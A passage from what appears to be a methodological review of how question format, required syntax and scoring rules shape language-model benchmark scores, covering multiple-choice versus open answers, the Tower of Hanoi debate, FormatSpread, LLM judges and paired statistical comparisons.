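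They then trained GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on one part of the questions and tested it on the rest. In one run the training covered every question in all four formats. In another, a random 30% of the questions appeared in all four formats and the others only as multiple choice. A third run had as many training examples as that one, but all of them were multiple choice. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the model solved:

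| Format | No extra training | All questions in four formats | 30% in four formats | Multiple choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| True or false | 62.6 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8 | 32.5 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| Open question | 26.6 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 26.6 |
| At least one format | 76.7 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 81.6 |
| All four formats | 12.1 | 19.6 | 17.0 | 12.1 |

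Training on four formats narrowed the gap between multiple-choice and open-question scores only slightly, from 21 points to 18. Training on multiple choice alone widened it to nearly 27, because the model improved at multiple choice but not at open questions. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice scores would have rated that run the best.

The share of questions solved in all four formats can't be higher than the share solved in the hardest one. Before training, the model solved 24.8% of the questions as blanks and 12.1% in all four formats, so about half the questions it solved as blanks were also solved in the other three formats. After training on all four formats, that proportion rose to 60%.

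The share solved in at least one format is harder to interpret because guessing inflates it. A model that guessed at random would solve half the true-or-false items and about 16% of the four-option multiple-choice items, so it would solve 58% of the questions in at least one format. The researchers measure robustness by dividing the all-format score by the any-format score, so lucky guesses make that measure too low. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the rewriting. People who checked a sample of the new versions judged that about 8% had not preserved the original answer.

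Training on all four formats helped only slightly on BIG-Bench Hard, an existing collection of questions that the researchers had not rewritten. Accuracy on open questions rose from 23.4% to 24.6%, while training on multiple choice alone lowered it to 22.3%. Much of the larger gain on the researchers' own questions may have come from learning how those particular formats worked. Model size made more difference than training, as a version of GLM4 with 32 billion parameters and no extra training solved 26.0% of the questions in all four formats, more than the smaller model did after training.

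### When options repair the grading

An evaluator may add options to make grading easier rather than to change the task. Epstein (2026) did this in *AusClinBench*, a test of Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for whom. It has 142 questions, and a program marks an answer correct only if every part matches the key exactly. Models answered each question once unaided and once with the text of the relevant rule in the prompt.

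When Epstein checked the answers of models that seemed to fail even when given the rule, many were right but worded differently from the key. For one question, the key was `entire_limb` and models had written "the entire limb". Epstein added a list of options to each of the eleven questions with keys of this kind. To keep the questions from becoming trivial, Epstein took most of the wrong options from answers that models had given.

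On the nine questions converted last, the change reduced the number of cases in which a model was wrong both with and without the rule from 107 to 16. Every model's overall score without the rule rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. On one question, the number of models that answered correctly rose from 0 to 27 out of 28.

This rise may have occurred because the models knew the answers all along and had lost points for their wording, or because the lists made the answers easier to find. Epstein concludes that the data can't show which explanation is right. A program that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and words like "the" would have corrected 25 of the 107 cases, so wording accounts for at least those. Most of the others differed from the key by a paraphrase, which a person would have to judge.

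Grading the old free answers by hand would do much to distinguish the explanations. If clinicians unaware of the purpose accepted 80 of the 107, wording would account for most of the change. Another approach is to show each model its own free answer and the options, without the question, and ask which option matches. The model could then translate its answer into the grader's words but would have less chance to work out a new one.

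Some questions were hard even with answer options. One rule allowed for "exceptional circumstances", but only 15 of 28 models chose the option that reflected this, even with that text in the prompt. On another question, no model chose the correct option unaided.

Adding options also changed the correction for chance. Many of the benchmark's answers have several parts, so Epstein calculates the chance of guessing each part correctly and multiplies these chances together. An answer with two yes-or-no parts has a one-in-four chance, while a free-text answer or a number counts as impossible to guess. The benchmark corrects the score for each question separately and reports the average. The correction takes less than a percentage point off GPT-6 Astra's score of 92.0% but lowers Llama 4 Maverick's from 51.5% to 45.6%, because a weaker model might be guessing on more questions.

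### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

The required answer can also be so long that writing it becomes the main difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

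In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model had to write every move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it left and the peg it reached. A simulator then checked each move. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it wrong. Models did well with few disks, got worse as the number grew and eventually failed every time. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain level of complexity.

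Critics objected that the test measured something else. According to Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, a published reply by Opus and Lawsen attributed many of the failures to ambiguous problems and to limits on how much a model can read and write. Critics also proposed asking for a program that prints the moves, which is very short:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
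    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(10, 0, 1, 2)
```

Running these lines produces all 1,023 moves. The program and the list express the same solution. Writing either one requires knowing the method, but writing the list also requires carrying out the method without a mistake and having room for the result.

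The next table shows how the last two requirements grow, using Srivastava and colleagues' estimate of about 12 tokens per move. The last two columns show how often a model would produce a perfect list if each move independently had a 99% or 99.9% chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect at 99% | Perfect at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 372 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,524 | 28% | 88% |
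| 8 | 255 | 3,060 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,140 | 0% | 2% |

In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply to the objection that the models lacked room for the answer. They say the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when the list of moves needs only a few thousand of the 64,000 tokens allowed. They also point out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is a good reply for puzzles of that size, since a model that makes an illegal move after 40 moves hasn't run out of space.

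This answer is weaker for the largest puzzles. The prompt told models to list every move both in the final answer and whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. With 12 disks, two copies of the list would take about 98,000 tokens, well over the limit. The researchers dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks because of this kind of concern. *BeyondBench* goes further and excludes any puzzle whose shortest solution would not fit in the model's output. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, it treats eight disks as a safe maximum, which leaves ample space for reasoning.

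**Carrying out the method.** As the table shows, a model that got 99% of moves right would appear to collapse between five and ten disks, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so its error rate per move there must have been far below 1%. A first mistake at around move 40 with eight disks suggests a rate nearer 2.5%. The model seems to have become less accurate on each move as the puzzle grew.

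Randomness in choosing tokens did not cause the failures. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token, but solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with some randomness. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on how well reasoning scales. It could also mean that the models had learned to avoid very long answers. Asking for the list would then partly measure their willingness to write it.

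Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. This suggests that the models' main problem was not a lack of the method. Critics pointed out that this result is expected for the Tower of Hanoi if the models already knew the algorithm. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers have to change places, and again the algorithm made little difference. The checkers puzzle became too hard at around 24 moves, so the length of the answers can't be the whole explanation.

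They object to the proposal to let models use programs because standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data. A model could reproduce one without understanding it, like a student who uses software for an exam on integration by hand. This is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of understanding. But a model's failure to write out the list of moves doesn't show that it lacks the method, either.

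Another of the four puzzles had a simpler fault, in that some versions had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents had to cross a river in a boat that held three people, but six or more pairs cannot all cross unless the boat holds four. The researchers have since removed the impossible versions. They note that models already failed the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

An evaluator can test the three requirements separately. Asking for a program tests whether the model knows the method, especially if the disks start in an unusual arrangement that the textbook program can't solve. *BeyondBench* generates such arrangements at random. To test execution, the evaluator can show the model positions from the middle of a solution and ask only for the next move. If the model gets 99.9% of single moves right but soon goes wrong in a full list, it has trouble keeping track of a long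 sequence. The evaluator can check for lack of space by recording whether each answer ended on its own or hit the token limit.

Giving the model a programming tool would combine the first two abilities again, because the computer would carry out whatever method the model wrote. Srivastava and colleagues found that taking tools away lowered accuracy across their tasks by about 17% for GPT-5 and about 44% for GPT-5 nano. The smaller model seems to depend more on the computer to do the steps. All the models in the Apple experiments date from early 2025 or before, so the number of disks at which they failed is weak evidence about newer ones.

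### Required syntax

Even a short answer may have to follow a strict syntax, such as JSON. In 2024, researchers reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON. Others disputed this, partly because the prompts being compared differed in more than the required format.

One such difference is the order of the fields. Both of these forms are valid JSON:

```
{"answer": 4042, "reasoning": "47 × 86 = 47 × 80 + 47 × 6 ..."}

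{"reasoning": "47 × 86 = 47 × 80 + 47 × 6 ...", "answer": 4042}
```

A model writes from left to right. If it has no separate stage for thinking, the upper form makes it give an answer before it has written any working, and the reasoning that follows can only justify the number. The lower form lets it work out the answer first. If a model does worse with the upper form than in plain text, the cause could be the lost reasoning rather than JSON itself. A model that thinks before it starts the JSON should be much less sensitive to the order, so results from 2024 are a poor guide to today's reasoning models.

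Raman and colleagues made models answer with a single letter to leave them no space to reason about the options. An evaluator who requires a single letter only for convenience may prevent that reasoning by accident.

Whether the software requests a format or enforces it also matters. Enforcement restricts the model to tokens that keep the answer valid. Epstein's benchmark enforced its format for most models, but three newer Claude models ran through a service that couldn't do this, so their prompts described the format instead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice replied with two JSON objects, the second correcting the first. The benchmark could not parse these answers and excluded them. One exclusion affected the model's unaided score, which would have been 73.7% instead of 74.3% if that answer had been marked wrong.

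That effect is small, but formatting mistakes can be more common. The chatbots in the news study had to put their chosen option between XML tags, and they got up to three more attempts if the software couldn't read the answer. Even so, 137 of the 1,497 errors (about 9%) were malformed answers from chatbots that had found the right information. Leaving out malformed answers can also distort a score. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only attempts that followed the requested format. DeepSeek-R1's score of 18.2% can't be a share of the planned 25 attempts, but it would fit 4 successes out of 22. If three attempts were missing and all of them were failures, counting them would lower the score to 16%.

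To measure how much the required syntax hurts performance, the evaluator can let the model answer in its own words and then ask it, in a separate request, to put that answer into the required form. If the free answer is right and the converted one is wrong, the model had the knowledge but made an error in the conversion. Comparing the converted answers with answers requested directly in the required form shows whether the syntax also affected the reasoning.

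In some tasks the syntax is a large part of what the evaluator wants to test. Semantic parsing, for example, means turning a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can run. A request for staff hired after 2020 who earn less than 50,000 might become:

```
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE hired > 2020 AND salary < 50000
```

Suppose a model fails to turn a sentence into a query in a company's own query language. The evaluator can ask for the same query in SQL, a common database language. If the model writes it correctly, it has probably understood the sentence but not learned the company's notation. If it fails in SQL too, the evaluator can give it a table of ten employees and ask for the names that the query should return. A correct list would show that the model understood the request but had difficulty expressing it as a query.

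## Scoring the answers and measuring the effect of format

A format effect is a difference between two scores, so it depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. The same answers can show a large effect under one rule and almost none under another.

### FormatSpread

The best-known figure for format effects comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, who built a tool called FormatSpread. It rests on a grammar, a set of rules for assembling prompts. The grammar can change the capital letters in a label such as "Passage", the characters after the label, the characters between fields and the style of any numbering, but it leaves the words alone. It treats these three layouts as equivalent:

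```
Passage: {text}
Answer: {text}

PASSAGE: {text}
ANSWER: {text}

passage {text} || answer {text}
```

The tool also keeps each prompt coherent. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any instruction that mentions them changes too.

If $m(p_i)$ is a model's accuracy with format $p_i$, the spread is the best score minus the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with about 1,000 questions per task. The prompts included one or five worked examples in the same format. People usually quote the largest spread between the best and worst formats, 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5 points. Still, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

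For the main results, they took the valid option that the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They also had the model generate text and checked whether it began with the right answer. Under this stricter rule, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also correlated with how often a model wrote any valid option (0.64 to 0.96), so part of the larger spread came from responses without one.

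One task shows how much the scoring rule matters. The model had to say whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. When the researchers compared probabilities, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When they checked the text the model wrote, the version with colons did better, 61.2% to 33.2%. If both results come from the same model and settings, which format suits the model better depends on the scoring method. An accuracy of 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, which could happen if the model gave the same rare label to nearly every passage.

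### Whether the grading is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o paraphrased from the originals. They scored most of the benchmarks in the usual way and then again with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and assessed whether the last two had the same meaning.

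Their most striking result was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles described earlier. With the usual scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge.

The judge also made the ranking of the models more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and averages 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates:

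| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The result for MATH supports their argument best. The usual scoring program for MATH accepts a correct answer in many forms because it simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's. A careful program can therefore score answers adequately when they have a definite form.

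The results on the three multiple-choice benchmarks are harder to interpret because switching to the judge changed the model's task as well as the grader. The usual scoring compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge graded text the model had written. A model that writes a response may explain its reasoning first, which could make its answers more consistent regardless of the grader. The comparison shows that sensitivity depends on the whole scoring method, but it can't show how many correct answers a rigid rule had rejected.

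Even with the judge, the rankings of the four models on GPQA were unstable, and the correlation between two templates' rankings averaged 0.50. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the correlation to 0.8, and swapping both neighbouring pairs lowers it to 0.6. Two templates therefore typically disagreed by more than two such swaps.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA the figure was 52%, so nearly half the questions had both correct and incorrect answers. As with Mistral's answers to decimals and percentages, a steady average can hide these changes.

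Full agreement across 12 templates is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly under each template would get all 12 right only 54% of the time. Still, people graded these answers, so a rigid scoring program can't have caused the changes between templates.

The reply also leaves some later results unexplained. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 separators, the accuracy of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters varied by 18 to 29 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points, which suggests that the model had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began. Regrading the stored answers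 by hand would show how many of the lost points came from wrong answers and how many from unreadable ones.

### Errors in the judge

A judge's error rate can depend on the format. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in each of two formats, but the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers in one format and 7% in the other. The scores will differ by four points. A judge can also hide a real effect of format, for instance by accepting so many vague answers that the scores in every format are close to the maximum.

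Hua and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, by regrading the ARC-Challenge answers with GPT-4o-mini. The two judges gave almost the same average and variation for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points under its own judging and 0.5 points under GPT-4o-mini. Its average was also slightly lower under its own judging (95.1% against 95.9%), so it wasn't favouring its own answers.

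A single template could account for most of this. If the Gemini judge scored Gemini seven points lower than the other judge did on one of the 12 templates and agreed with it on the rest, the standard deviation would be about two points and the average would fall by 0.6. An evaluator with only the Gemini judge would have attributed the extra variation to the model under test.

Scores can also vary with the wording of the judge's prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluator adds typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to that prompt and checks whether the scores change. A larger rewrite counts as a new measuring instrument and needs its own test. To compare formats, the evaluator should also have people grade a sample of answers from each format without knowing the judge's scores, because an overall error rate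 would not show whether the judge is harsher on one format.

### Probabilities or written answers

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one of them, the multiple-choice RedSage-Bench, two recent models moved in opposite directions when the scoring method changed:

| Scoring method | Gemma-4 | Qwen3.6 |
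|---|---|---|
| Extract the answer from written text | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| Compare the options' log-probabilities | 86.6% | 59.2% |

Comparing log-probabilities gives a model no room to reason before it answers, which may explain Qwen3.6's lower score with that method. Elsewhere in the audit, Gemma-4 often failed to give answers the software could read, so it may have lost points on written answers for the same reason. These two cases are extreme, as the median gap between the two methods was 2.8 points among the eight models affected.

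The choice of denominator can matter even more. In another benchmark, models had to name the weakness behind a software vulnerability, and the official scoring program left out answers it could not read. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were right, so its official score was 100%, but it would be 0.2% if every question counted. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, the generation settings and the grading, the model scored 70.9%.

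Re-scoring applies a new rule to stored answers, while re-generation collects new answers after a change to the prompt or the settings. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the grading exactly, because the answers stay the same. On one set of stored answers, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did. The grading rule alone caused this gap, so it doesn't reflect any difference in the model's knowledge.

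An evaluator who stores the full responses can test for a format effect by re-scoring them. If format A beats format B by ten points under a strict rule and by one point under a lenient rule that people have checked, about nine points of the gap came from how the model wrote its answers. Re-scoring can't recover answers that the model never finished. RedSage-Bench's official settings stopped generation at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off during its reasoning. Letting the model finish required new responses and raised its score by 85.9 points.

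### Answers the software can't read

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much of a format effect comes from unreadable answers. The index is the spread in accuracy across five templates, which asked for a bare answer, JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. Unlike most changes in FormatSpread, these templates also change the required form of the answer. A companion index is the spread in the share of answers that the software could read.

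Mehta tested four models on seven question sets, with 200 questions from each and five runs of every prompt. The table gives the average spread over the question sets, in percentage points:

| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

To control for length, Mehta added spaces until the prompts for each question set had the same number of characters. Tokenisers divide spaces in different ways, so token counts still varied across templates by a median of 4.1%. Keeping only the cases where token counts were within 5% of each other hardly changed the average spread (39.4 points instead of 39.1). Differences in prompt length therefore explain little of the effect.

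Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses to the JSON template with the three backticks that mark a code block in Markdown, although the prompt forbade Markdown. The software could parse only 2.8% of its JSON answers, and its accuracy was 0.7%. Removing the backticks before parsing might have recovered many of these answers.

Across all the results, readable answers and accuracy had a correlation of 0.825. Some of this follows from the scoring rule, because an unreadable answer counts as wrong:

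$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share readable} \times \text{accuracy among readable answers}$$

If a model were right on 80% of its readable answers in every format, each percentage point lost in readability would lower accuracy by 0.8 points. Mehta's regression, which accounts for differences between models, question sets and templates, estimates a drop of 0.82 points. For each format, the evaluator should report both the share of answers that are readable and the accuracy on those answers, since together they show whether the loss came from unreadable answers. Accuracy on readable answers should be compared with caution, like the quality of legal chess moves, because the readable answers in two formats may come from different questions.

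Mehta also limited responses to 24 tokens, which is enough for a letter or a short JSON object but hardly enough for the template that asked for reasoning before the answer. Some of the unreadable answers may have been cut off before the requested line. The four models are also older, so the figures are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

Scoring software may still record the wrong answer from a response it can read. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. The prompt asked for a final line giving the letter of the answer, but the scoring program searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model wrote "The answer is B" and then explained why C was wrong, the program recorded C. The trained models wrote less, so this error affected their scores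 less, and on one test they appeared to gain 29.8 points. The gain disappeared when the program read the requested line first.

The researchers recorded how often that line was missing. On Greek mathematics problems, one trained Qwen model scored 83.3%, while the original model scored 92.9%. The trained model left out the line in 18.2% of its responses, compared with 3.3% for the original. Among responses that included the line, the trained model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. Most of the apparent loss in mathematics therefore occurred in responses without the line. Some of those responses may have been correct but hard to extract, and others may have been to problems the model couldn't solve.

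They also found a smaller error in how the program read numbers. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so the program read a correct 17.500 (seventeen thousand five hundred) as 17.5 and marked it wrong. It could also mark a wrong answer correct by reading 3,5 (three and a half) as 35.

### Comparing the same items in pairs

Once the grading is sound, the evaluator can ask whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. Both formats use the same items, so the analysis should compare them item by item. In an invented example with 200 items, the results look like this:

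| | Right in format B | Wrong in format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in format A | 115 | 25 |
| Wrong in format A | 15 | 45 |

The model scores 70% in format A and 65% in format B. The 160 items with the same result in both formats contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the 25 items that only A got right and the 15 that only B did. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts and $n$ is the number of items, the gap and its standard error are

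$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the gap is 5 points and the standard error is about 3.1, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 11 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of items would give a standard error of 4.7. Pairing the scores by item lowers the standard error because an item that is hard in one format is usually hard in the other.

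McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used to compare models, gives the probability that a fair coin would split the 40 changed items at least as unevenly as 25 to 15. That probability is about 15%, which is only weak evidence that format A is better. With four times as many items and the same proportions, the standard error would halve and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

The results should report the 40 changed items as well as the 5-point gap. If 20 items had changed in each direction, the gap would have been zero, but a fifth of the answers would still have depended on the version. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models. The combination of template and item, rather than a general advantage of some templates, accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual items, and one template was rarely the best for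 every item.

Some studies instead report output consistency, which *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines as the share of items on which a model gives identical predictions under different templates. Consistency can be lower than the share of items with the same score. In the example, the model could have given two different wrong answers to many of the 45 items it got wrong in both formats. Consistency tends to fall as the evaluator adds templates, so a figure for 12 templates isn't comparable with one for two.

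### Running each prompt more than once

Some of the 40 items might have changed even if the evaluator had run format A twice. A model that answers an item correctly 80% of the time will give one right and one wrong answer in 32% of pairs of runs. In Mehta's experiment, 42.3% of the prompts produced more than one distinct answer over five identical runs.

The simplest check is to run one format twice and count the items that change. If 30 of the 200 items change between two runs of format A, then most of the 40 changes between A and B are probably not due to format. *Brittlebench*, a 2026 benchmark of prompt sensitivity, divides the variation in results into item difficulty, the effect of the prompts and variation between runs. Without repeated runs, variation between runs is counted as part of the effect of the prompts, so the estimate of that effect is an upper bound.

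With several runs, the evaluator should average the results for each item in each format, take the difference between the two averages, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences over items. Five runs of 200 items are not 1,000 separate items. If $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the true format effect from item to item, $\sigma_r^2$ the average variance between runs of one prompt, and $r$ the number of runs per format, then

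$$\text{SE}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2+2\sigma_r^2/r}{n}}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. If half the variance in the example came from variation between runs, five runs per format would lower the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.4, and unlimited runs would lower it to 2.2. Testing 400 items once each would also lower it to 2.2, with less than half as many model calls as the five runs. Adding items is therefore usually the better way to measure the average effect, but finding out which items the format affects requires more runs.

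Always taking the most probable token makes the results more repeatable, but when two answers are almost equally probable, any small change to the prompt can still reverse their order. The evaluator can also test several trivial edits, such as an extra blank line, and check whether the format change has a larger effect.

### Why the spread exaggerates

The gap between the highest and lowest of several measured scores is, on average, larger than the true gap, because chance partly determines which scores are highest and lowest. Suppose ten formats all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator tests each on a different set of 100 items. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is then about 3.08 standard errors, or 14 points, even though the true gap is zero.

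The next table gives the expected spread, in points, when there is no format effect at all. It assumes a true accuracy of 70% and separate items for each format:

| Formats | 100 items each | 400 items each | 1,000 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 18.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.3 |

Using the same items in every format lowers these figures, because a sample that happens to be easy raises all the scores together. If the formats agree as much as they did in the 200-item example, each figure falls by about a third. FormatSpread's ten formats shared about 1,000 items, so chance might explain around three points of its median spread of 7.5, but nowhere near 76 points.

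Sclar and colleagues rightly call their ten-format results a lower bound, since testing more formats can widen the spread but not narrow it. When they searched 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. The measured spread therefore tends to be too low for the full set of possible formats and too high for the formats tested, so it means little without the number of formats and items.

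With five templates and 1,000 independent answers to each, chance alone would produce a spread of about three points. Mehta's templates share the same questions, which reduces this effect. Even so, the lowest spread Mehta reports, 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, could be largely noise. Confidence intervals from resampling the question sets don't remove this bias, because chance has already inflated the spread in every set.

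A permutation test gives a fairer baseline for the spread in scores across formats. The evaluator shuffles the format labels among each item's results, recalculates the spread, and repeats this a thousand times. The shuffled spreads estimate how much scores would vary if format made no difference. If the real spread is 14 points and the shuffled ones average 9, chance could account for most of the real spread.

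The spread also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. In Su and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 33.0% with the worst separator, a question mark, to 78.6% with the best, a spread of 45.6 points. The average was 69.3% and the standard deviation 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for about 60% of the variance, so most separators must have given fairly similar results. The standard deviation summarizes typical variation better than the spread does, though it too includes some noise.

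Luck also affects which format scores best. If ten formats all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on a separate set of 100 items, the highest score will be about 77% on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the format using one set of items and report its accuracy on another.

### When models respond differently

A format that lowers every model's score by five points doesn't affect comparisons between them. Format distorts comparisons when the size or direction of its effect depends on the model, which is called a model-by-format interaction. In the RedSage-Bench results, Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 by 40.2 points on written answers but trailed it by 27.4 on log-probabilities. Qwen3.6's relative position therefore changed by 67.6 points between the two methods, which is the size of the interaction. Averaging the methods gives Gemma-4 about 66% and Qwen3.6 about 73%, a gap that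 matches neither method's result.

To test an interaction, the evaluator calculates each model's format effect on each item and subtracts one model's effect from the other's. This difference is noisier than a single format effect. If each model's effect has a standard error of 3.1 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the evaluator needs roughly twice as many items for the same precision. Finding a significant effect in one model but not in the other doesn't establish an interaction, because the two effects may be almost the same size.

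How well a format suits one model poorly predicts how well it suits another. In Sclar and colleagues' tests, when one of two formats was better for one model, it was also better for a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Model rankings therefore varied with format. If LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that their order would reverse by at least two points in another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

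Berriche and colleagues found that standardising the evaluation moved nine of their ten models by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. To see whether the choice of questions could explain this, they resampled the questions 5,000 times and recomputed both rankings on each sample. Every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. Standardising changed the prompts, token limits and grading together, so the moves can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

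### What to report

The choice of items, prompts and runs adds random error, which shrinks as the evaluator collects more of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model, the temperature (which controls the randomness of token choice) and the scoring method as fixed choices, whose influence remains however many items the evaluator adds. A study that uses one scoring method on 10,000 items will have a small standard error but could reach the opposite conclusion with another method. The remedy is to report the result under each reasonable choice.

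For two formats, a useful report gives the exact prompts, both scores, the share of unreadable or unfinished answers in each, and the number of items that changed in each direction. It also gives the standard error of the paired difference and the number of runs. In the invented example, the scores, changed items and standard error fit in one sentence: "Format A scored 70% and format B 65% on 200 items; 25 items were right only in A and 15 only in B, a difference of 5 points with a standard error of 3.1 points." With more formats, the evaluator should give every score so readers can see whether the spread comes from one bad format or from general variation.

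The report should include the scoring rule as runnable code and, if a model judges the answers, that model's name, prompt and settings. Berriche and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw responses so that others can apply a different rule without running the models again.

Sclar and colleagues accept that someone who builds a system around a single prompt can reasonably test only that prompt, since the system's users will never see the others. The score then describes the model with that prompt, and a comparison with another model is fair only if the evaluator also looked for a format that suits the other model.

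## Inferring knowledge from a difference between formats

If the scoring is sound and a model's results differ between formats by more than chance would produce, what the difference shows about the model's knowledge depends on which formats the model passed.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in every format | The model has the knowledge and can use it in all of them | It remembers these items, or every version contains the same hint | New items; the prompt without its key information |
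| Success in one format, without listed options | The model has the knowledge but has trouble with the other formats | Luck, or a prompt that reveals the answer | More runs; a version without the suspected hint |
| Success only with listed options | The model can recognise or choose a right answer | Guessing, elimination or clues in the options | The options without the question; wrong options that are harder to reject |
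| Failure in every format | The model may lack the knowledge | A difficulty that all the formats share | Easy items in the same formats; more room to think |

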